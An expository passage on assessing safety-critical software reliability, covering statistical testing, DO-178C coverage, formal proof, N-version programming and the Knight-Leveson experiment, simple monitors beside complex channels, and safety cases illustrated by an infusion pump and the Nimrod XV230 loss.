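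Daniels and Tudor conclude that modelling software failures in this way is "fundamentally flawed", except in special cases such as a simple interlock with no memory. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini call the date example a textbook mistake, because a proper test would sample all the dates on which people will use the program. They are right about the mathematics, but testers can sample dates only if they realise that dates matter. The GPS case shows how easily a developer can miss such a dependency.

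Choosing a system's settings after the test breaks the same premise. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) deals with programs that sort inputs into two classes, such as faulty and sound. If engineers choose such a program's operating point after seeing the results, the program can look more reliable than it would in an equivalent test with the operating point fixed beforehand.

### Testing faster than real time

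Some systems receive inputs so seldom that engineers can test years of service in a short time. If each mission contains only a few inputs, each input may have a higher failure probability, and the test needs fewer of them. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for their 10⁻⁹ requirement, assuming that each test input took a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
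|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much with the systems that concerned them. A digital flight control system reads at least about 10 inputs a second, and its designers cannot slow it down for testing. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second may be too short to process one, and checking the answer also takes time.

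The argument for relying on testing is much stronger for protection systems, which is why engineers could test Sizewell B's software successfully. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown about once a year, 3,000 realistic simulated shutdowns represent about 3,000 years of service. If the software resets itself, each simulation also starts from the same state, so the results of separate tests are plausibly independent.

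Cheap computing has extended this approach. Ten million simulated copies of a flight control program could accumulate Butler and Finelli's 10¹⁰ hours in six weeks. In their retrospective article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could run far more simulated testing than in 1993, but pointed out that the main doubts would then be about the test harness, which feeds the system its inputs, and the oracle.

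A rough calculation shows how much these doubts can matter. Suppose engineers simulate 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without seeing a failure, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in the harness or the oracle hid every failure. If the true failure rate were then 10⁻⁵ per hour, that possibility alone would contribute 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, to the expected failure rate. That is a hundred times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. Simulating ten times as many hours would not reduce this contribution, but checking the harness might.

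Many short runs are also not equivalent to a few long ones, as Daniels and Tudor point out. Engineers could have simulated a million Patriot batteries for an hour each without finding the clock fault, which caused failures only after many hours.

### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know more about a system than the black-box premise assumes. They may have read the code, proved some of its properties or built similar systems before. Such evidence can justify a stronger prior, but the evidence itself needs support.

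Suppose a company has used the same development method for n earlier products, and all of them met their reliability targets. If we know little else about the method, the expected probability that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones and few companies know whether their earlier products met such strict targets.

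Daniels and Tudor argue that aviation has a better record than this suggests. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they trace no airliner losses in nearly 30 years under the industry's main standard to software that failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but reply that using it to predict the safety of the next aircraft is itself a statistical inference, and that Daniels and Tudor have not shown how strong it is. The record also excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong, such as the 737 MAX crashes.

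Evidence that a program has no faults at all would help much more. A faultless program never fails, however long it runs, so its future does not depend on the length of the test. Suppose that an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a simple program is faultless, and believes that it would otherwise fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. After 30,000 hours without failure, the probability that it has a fault falls from 10 per cent to:

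(0.1 × e^(−3)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−3)) = 0.0055, or about half a per cent

But if a faulty version would fail only once in 10 million hours, the same test would leave the probability at almost 10 per cent. The result depends on two beliefs that the assessor may find hard to justify. Researchers using conservative Bayesian inference therefore calculate the worst result that any prior in a range would give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) does this for failure-free operation.

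### No universal limit

Littlewood and Strigini showed how much failure-free operation a claim about software reliability needs at a given level of confidence, so that readers could judge whether the test was feasible. Other writers have often credited them with showing that nobody can establish a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In 2011 they denied having set any such limit, and said that applying the same limits to all systems would be "absurd". A reactor protection program may be only a few lines long, while an air traffic control system connects many computers and people, so engineers can collect very different evidence about them.

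Regulators can still set a limit as a matter of policy. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. Requirements have since become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while the one proposed for a later British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion.

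Littlewood and Strigini argue that when the evidence cannot support such a requirement, society can keep the system out of service or openly accept a weaker claim, at least for the early part of its life. Some systems may turn out to be much more reliable than anyone could have shown before they entered service. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 post to a system safety mailing list, puts the demonstrated failure rate of critical computers on airliners such as the Airbus A320 at about 10⁻⁸ per hour. That figure is based on hundreds of millions of hours of airline operation with passengers on board.

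## Software faults, verification and redundant versions

Software does not crack, corrode or wear out. Its faults are all systematic, and are there from the day someone writes it. Butler and Finelli remark that a program, taken by itself, has no reliability to measure, because it either meets its specification or doesn't. It still fails at unpredictable moments, because the world outside decides which inputs it gets. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and K inputs arrive per hour in no particular order, then:

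P(failure by time t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

This is the exponential model for a part that breaks at random, with pK as the failure rate, but here all the randomness comes from the inputs.

Even a crude mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe a program in which someone typed "y[i]" instead of "y[j]", giving one point the vertical position of another. This fault caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests. A program with that fault alone would have a 77 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests.

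Engineers who load a beam with a few different weights can safely infer how it will behave at the weights in between. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that limited software testing rarely supports this kind of inference, because a program can behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs.

### Code that suited one rocket

The routine that destroyed the first Ariane 5 came from Ariane 4, where it aligned the inertial units before launch. Alignment took at least 45 minutes, so Ariane 4's engineers let the routine run for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could then restart it without aligning the units again. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the routine stayed in the software. The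 Ariane 5 Inquiry Board presumed that the team had not wanted to change code that worked well.

Engineers had looked for this type of fault. They analysed every operation that might produce a number too large for the computer to handle, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, arguing that these values were physically limited or had a large margin. That argument was wrong for one of the three on Ariane 5. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used the new rocket's trajectory to check it, and the source code contained no explanation of the decision, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to question it.

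The National Research Council cites the case to show that whether software is dependable varies with the system it runs in, since the same code was dependable in one rocket and disastrous in another. The Board also criticised the programme's view that software is correct until shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

### What certifiers ask for instead of a failure rate

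No affordable test can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Aviation authorities therefore ask for evidence that the software correctly implements its requirements. Most developers supply it by following DO-178C, a set of guidelines that industry and regulators wrote together. The guidelines assign software to one of five levels, according to the worst failure condition it could cause:

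| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Objectives in the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition's separate effect on each decision | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of each decision | 65 |
| C | Major | Every statement in the program | 57 |
| D | Minor | No coverage of the code required | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | Nothing | None |

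The previous edition is DO-178B, from 1992. DO-178C has 71 objectives in all, according to Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*.

Many of the objectives require developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Developers also trace code back to requirements, because code that no requirement calls for may do something nobody intended. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must do more of the checks.

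The FAA leaves much of the oversight to FAA-approved engineers who work for the manufacturer. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, acknowledges that this may look like a conflict of interest, but reports the argument that these engineers know the system better than outside reviewers would. Congressional investigators of the 737 MAX were more critical of the FAA's oversight.

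### A worked example of test coverage

The Level A criterion is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false question, and a decision combines conditions to determine what the program does. Testers must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has selected it (A) and either the switches detect weight on the wheels (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

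| Test | A: selected | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Allowed |
| 2 | False | True | False | Refused |
| 3 | True | False | False | Refused |
| 4 | True | False | True | Allowed |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and of tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with ten conditions typically needs about 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

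Level B requires only one test for each outcome. Testers could set all three conditions to true, then change A to false. A program that wrongly used "A and B and C" would pass both tests, but it would fail test 1 in the table.

MC/DC can miss mistakes too. If the programmer wrote the decision to allow reverse thrust when exactly one of B and C is true, the program would pass all four tests, and they would achieve full MC/DC. But it would refuse reverse thrust on an ordinary landing, when there is weight on the wheels and they are spinning. Testers would probably catch this mistake, because under DO-178C they derive their tests from the requirements, and an ordinary landing is an obvious case to try. Coverage only measures how much of the code those tests have exercised.

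Rushby identifies two further benefits of this arrangement. The requirements must be about as detailed as the code for tests derived from them to reach every branch, and developers must explain any code that no such test can reach. But coverage can't reveal a bad requirement. If the decision depended on the weight switches alone, every test could pass and the aircraft could still land too softly to trigger them, as the Tupolev did in Moscow.

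### What a formal proof adds

A test checks a program on one input or one sequence of inputs, while a formal proof shows that the program has some property for every input that satisfies the stated assumptions. For the reverse-thrust decision, a computer could compare the program with the requirement in all eight cases. Larger programs have far too many states to check one by one, so verification tools analyze whole groups of states at once.

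DO-178C lets developers use proofs as evidence if the method is sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but never misses an error of the kind it is meant to find. The mathematical model must also represent the software conservatively.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) emphasise in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a proof still depends on its specification, which may be wrong. Engineers could have validly proved that the conversion that failed in Ariane 5's inertial units would never overflow at the speeds Ariane 4 reached, and Ariane 5 would still have broken up. But they would have had to write down the maximum speed as an assumption, which someone could then have compared with Ariane 5's trajectory. The Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of such limits.

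A proof also relies on a model of the computer. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, discuss programs that must finish each task by a deadline. Analysts can calculate the longest time a task could take, but the result may be wrong if the processor's manual misstates how long an instruction waits. A proof about source code also does not cover mistakes the compiler makes when translating it into machine code. Compilers seldom go through the demanding approval process for development tools, which is one reason certifiers require extensive tests of the translated program.

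### The aviation record and the "probability of perfection"

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that aircraft accidents come from bad requirements, not from failed verification. Rushby had earlier found the same pattern in software, tracing essentially all software failures, even in lesser accidents and incidents, to improper requirements and none to programming errors. In 2008, for example, an Airbus A330 got into trouble near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

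The evidence for this pattern comes from incident reports and anecdotes, because manufacturers don't publish their internal data. It suggests that verification catches most programming mistakes before they matter, but it doesn't show which DO-178 objectives are responsible. Rushby thinks that long experience, cautious design changes and a strong safety culture may also have helped. If so, a newcomer who met the same objectives might not get the same results.

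Under certification rules, a catastrophic failure must be a hundred times rarer than a hazardous one, but the corresponding software levels differ mainly in how much evidence of correctness they require. Nobody has shown that the extra reviews and tests make failures a hundred times rarer. The National Research Council accepts that a better process can produce better software, but considers the correlation too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable.

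Rushby answers with an idea that Littlewood and others had developed. Reviews, tests and proofs may not measure how often a program fails, but they can make it more likely that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never have a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is stricter than correctness in one respect, because a program that correctly implements a bad requirement isn't perfect. It is also more lenient, because harmless mistakes don't count. A perfect program never fails, so:

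P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, to 1. They rely on testing to show that the second factor, the chance that imperfect software fails on a given demand, is below, typically, 10⁻³. If they accepted a 10 per cent chance of imperfection, testers would need to show only 10⁻² to support the same overall claim. By the rule of three, that would take about 300 failure-free demands instead of 3,000. Aviation certifiers give no credit for the second factor, so their whole reliability claim depends on the chance of imperfection.

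Rushby doubts that DO-178B brought that chance down to 10⁻⁹. He guesses from the incidents that recent aircraft software failed about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, which might keep the second factor below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴ that Level A software is imperfect.

This argument partly answers the objection by explaining how evidence of correctness could support a claim about failures. But Rushby worked backwards from a rough failure rate, and says he cut corners by mixing rates per hour with probabilities per demand. Working forwards from 71 completed objectives to a probability of perfection still requires judgement.

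### Three versions and a vote

Since a spare copy of a program has the same faults as the original, engineers have tried using different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. With three versions, it fails only when at least two fail on the same input. If each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent:

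P(at least two fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in a million executions and the system runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour:

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Three ordinary programs thus appear to make a very reliable system. But without assuming that the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli can say only that the system's hourly failure probability is between zero and about 10⁻². If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, the probability would be 3.6 × 10⁻³, no better than for one version. Even if they shared only one failure in a thousand, those shared failures would add 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, more than 300 times the result calculated assuming independence.

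In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Engineers can reduce this risk in hardware by giving each unit its own casing, power supply and electrical shielding, but this doesn't always work. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Separate programming teams can also work in different buildings, but they have read the same specification and may find the same parts of it difficult.

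Differences in how hard inputs are can be enough to link the failures of redundant versions, even if no developer copies another's mistakes. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. When the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version is more likely to fail too.

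Testing the versions together can't show that they fail independently at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions failed independently, the rate of simultaneous failures would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no simultaneous failure.

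### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested independence on less reliable programs, whose simultaneous failures they could count. They asked 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs and compared every answer with that of a separate, thoroughly checked program.

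Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Their test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 required.

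Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

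Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected strongly. They said the experiment's student programmers had used a casual process, the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. Their own experiment at UCLA had produced six versions, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

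In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence concerns failures, not faults. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not published a statistical test of whether this happened. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification. A programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had written a version whose failures coincided with those of a version by a student with no professional experience.

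A second experiment, led by NASA, supports Knight and Leveson in rejecting the assumption that versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used 20 versions from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of Knight and Leveson's critics took part. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but that would not justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. They also argued that if two versions fail in different ways, the voter will detect the disagreement and not pass on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure. That is true in an aircraft that needs continuous control, but less so on a railway. In Gothenburg, Swedish engineers ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs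 disagreed.

Voting can still make software more reliable when the versions do not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions with a vote, an 18-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement for three average versions would have been nearly 500-fold. Burns and Littlewood conclude that diversity is a good way to build reliable software but a poor way to calculate how reliable a particular system is.

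Cost used to limit N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generated versions. Models trained on similar code may well share misconceptions, as programmers with the same training do. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) discusses this danger. Most studies of generated code have measured whether it is correct or how much the versions differ, and neither shows whether the versions fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) aims to measure this directly, using 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages.

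### A simple channel beside a complex one

Engineers can also pair a complex system with one simple enough to verify thoroughly. At Sizewell B, the main software for shutting down the reactor has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The hard-wired backup does much less, and either system alone can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the backup might have been simple enough to support a claim of perfection.

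They show that this changes the arithmetic. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying A's probability of failure by B's probability of being imperfect is valid because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but a perfect channel handles hard demands too. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which is the worst case. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁵.

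In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If A fails in testing because of a misunderstood requirement, the assessor should also worry about B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, return to this difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to add a separate allowance, C, for anything that could defeat both channels:

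P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest a cautious value of 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British guidance recommends for common-cause failures in civil nuclear systems. This brings the total in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would only reduce the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. From then on, engineers gain more by checking the shared requirements and sensors than by improving either channel.

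Aircraft designers use a related arrangement in which a simple monitor watches a complex system. For example, a fuel management program decides which pumps to run and when. Its monitor could check only that the engines have fuel and that the aircraft stays balanced. If either check fails, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the program's output. This works well when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Because the monitor checks the safety requirements directly, it can also catch mistakes in the program's more detailed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such monitors for machine-learned components, whose inner workings are much harder to verify.

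A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and the damage from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily loses some electricity output. On Ariane 5, a simple check in the inertial units detected a number that was too large and shut down two healthy computers in flight. The Inquiry Board noted that the computers could have kept running and supplied their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

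## Safety cases: arguing from evidence to a decision

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A monitor inside the pump should stop the motor if it runs too fast. Engineers have made the motor run too fast 3,000 times, and the monitor has stopped it every time. By the rule of three, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

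This result doesn't settle whether a hospital should use the pump. Someone still has to explain why the tests resemble what happens on a ward, how often the motor is likely to run away, what else could cause an overdose, and why the remaining risk is acceptable for these patients.

The last step of the traditional process is to present that explanation as a safety case, which argues from the evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides British military aviation, adopts the York researcher Tim Kelly's principle that a safety case needs both supporting evidence and an argument that explains how the evidence shows the system is safe.

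### From nuclear licensing to offshore oil

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces safety cases to the Windscale fire of 1957, Britain's most serious nuclear accident. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 then made them part of nuclear licensing. Elsewhere, regulators mostly relied on prescriptive rules that told companies exactly what to do. They tended to write these rules after accidents and could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them.

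In July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to show themselves as well as a regulator that their activities were safe. Safety cases became compulsory offshore in 1992. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, reports that most regulated sectors in Britain now use them, and AI developers have begun to consider them for frontier models.

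Inspectors check rules and goals differently. A rule might require the pump's alarm to reach a certain loudness, which an inspector can check with a meter. A goal might require that nurses notice a fault in time. The company could then use a flashing light or a phone message, but the inspector would have to judge whether its argument that nurses would notice in time was convincing.

Prescriptive rules rest on arguments too. Rushby describes a standards committee as building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, usually without recording the argument. An engineer with an unusual design may then not know whether following the rule still gives the intended protection. Cullen recommended using both rules and goals.

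### A small safety case for a pump

A safety case has three kinds of ingredient. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is what people have observed or measured. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. With invented figures, part of the pump's case might look like this:

- Context: the pump gives morphine to adults on a general ward, and trained nurses program it.
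- Top claim: the pump gives a dangerous overdose less than once in a million hours of use.
  - Sub-claim 1: a runaway motor causes a dangerous overdose at most once in 10 million hours. The evidence is 30,000 hours of running without a runaway, plus the 3,000 tests of the monitor.
  - Sub-claim 2: the drug almost never pours in under gravity when a nurse opens the pump. The evidence is a series of tests on a clamp that closes as the door opens.
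  - Sub-claim 3: nurses very rarely program a dangerous dose that the pump accepts. The evidence comes from a trial on a simulated ward and tests of the pump's dose limits.
  - Sub-claim 4: no other cause adds significantly to the risk. The evidence is a hazard analysis using FMEA and STPA.

The company argues that the first three risks add up to less than the limit and that the fourth sub-claim rules out any others. For the runaway motor, it multiplies a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour by the monitor's failure probability of 10⁻³ to get 10⁻⁷ per hour.

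A reviewer then asks whether the monitor and the motor controller share a flow sensor. If they do, a sensor that reads too low will make the controller speed up the motor and will hide the excess flow from the monitor. The tests could not have revealed this, because the sensor was working in all 3,000 of them. If one runaway in 100 came from a faulty sensor, this cause alone would produce a dangerous overdose at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or once in a million hours, which is the whole allowance.

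The reviewer's objection is a defeater, a specific reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to resolve one. The company could refute the objection by showing that the monitor has its own sensor. If the objection is right, the company has to change the pump or the argument. It may also accept a small remaining doubt, provided it examines the doubt and records the decision.

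### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot air duct. The fuel probably escaped through a valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in again near the duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, so a search for broken parts could have missed the danger. Designers had created it in three stages, adding the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit that used it in about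 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the resulting errors:

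| Entry in the safety case | Condition of the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay around the duct would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such equipment |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

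Air and ground crews could have corrected these entries, but very few people at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed.

BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The hazard of fire from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task. The Ministry's team later rated the fire risk as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

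Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. But the flying record was poor evidence about this hazard, because the refuelling equipment was newer than the aircraft, the RAF had begun to fly its Nimrods much harder, and ageing had made maintenance more difficult. The record also included a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. As with Challenger's O-rings, people took survival as proof of safety and paid too little attention to the warnings.

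Haddon-Cave believed a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he still called safety cases "invaluable".

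### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, thinks the problem extends beyond one badly prepared case. She advised the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then argued against regulating American industries through safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She summarised her objections in a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list.

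Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is, and reviewers who follow their argument have the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of it.

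Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company might submit. A European regulator told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his colleagues to understand, so they accepted the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. Staffing is also a problem. By her figures, Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

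Finally, she says that advocates have not shown that safety cases work better than prescriptive regulation. Civil aviation relies on prescriptive regulation and has one of the best safety records of any industry.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to regulate North Sea oil after Piper Alpha, responds to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2014). He found no source for her claim that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He also points out that nobody can prove that following a set of rules will make a system safe. Rules suit the American nuclear submarines that Leveson uses as a model, because one organisation runs a few similar types, but most offshore platforms are unique. The Military Aviation Authority similarly notes that airlines operate in much more stable and predictable conditions than military aircraft.

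Wilkinson would counter confirmation bias with a capable regulator who challenges each case rigorously. This is a good answer for Britain or Norway, but in giving it he concedes much of Leveson's argument about countries with few inspectors. Wilkinson also considers Nimrod too flawed an example to discredit the method. Andrew Rae, a York researcher sympathetic to safety cases, was less comfortable with that defence. He compared it to insisting that a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour when everyone drives it at 50.

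### Looking for reasons to doubt

If people naturally look for support, one remedy is to make them look for objections. In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false and try to eliminate them one by one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which the pump can illustrate:

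- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a report of an overdose from a runaway motor.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the engineers tested an older version of the monitor.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The shared sensor is an example, because all the test results could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong.

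Confidence should grow as engineers eliminate serious doubts, but a long list of eliminated doubts can mislead. A team could dispose of 50 trivial objections and still overlook a serious one, such as a doubt about a sensor.

Independent reviewers may think of objections that the developers missed, provided they read the safety case. QinetiQ was independent but approved the Nimrod case without reading it. Reviewing is also hard because, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers have to extract the argument from documents that are often written for readers who know the system as well as its developers do.

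Stroud describes how, in British nuclear practice, a justification has two "legs". The first assesses how well the supplier developed the system. In the second, people independent of the supplier run their own checks, such as statistical tests or automated analysis of the code. The same activity can't count towards both legs. The second leg therefore produces new evidence, which reading a safety case does not. A comparable check on the Nimrod, such as sending someone to look inside the bay, would have shown that the bay had no fire suppression.

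### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the search for defeaters part of building the case. In many safety cases, the sub-claims make the larger claim more likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the sub-claims are.

In the pump's case, the first three sub-claims would not be enough, because some fourth cause might produce overdoses. Sub-claim 4 states that there is no such cause. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim. Stating it explicitly lets reviewers challenge it, though it may still be false. If the company has no evidence for it, the side claim stays in the case, visibly unsupported.

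They also ask whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to measure this compares the probability of the evidence, E, under the claim and under a counterclaim:

score = [P(E | claim) − P(E | counterclaim)] / [P(E | claim) + P(E | counterclaim)]

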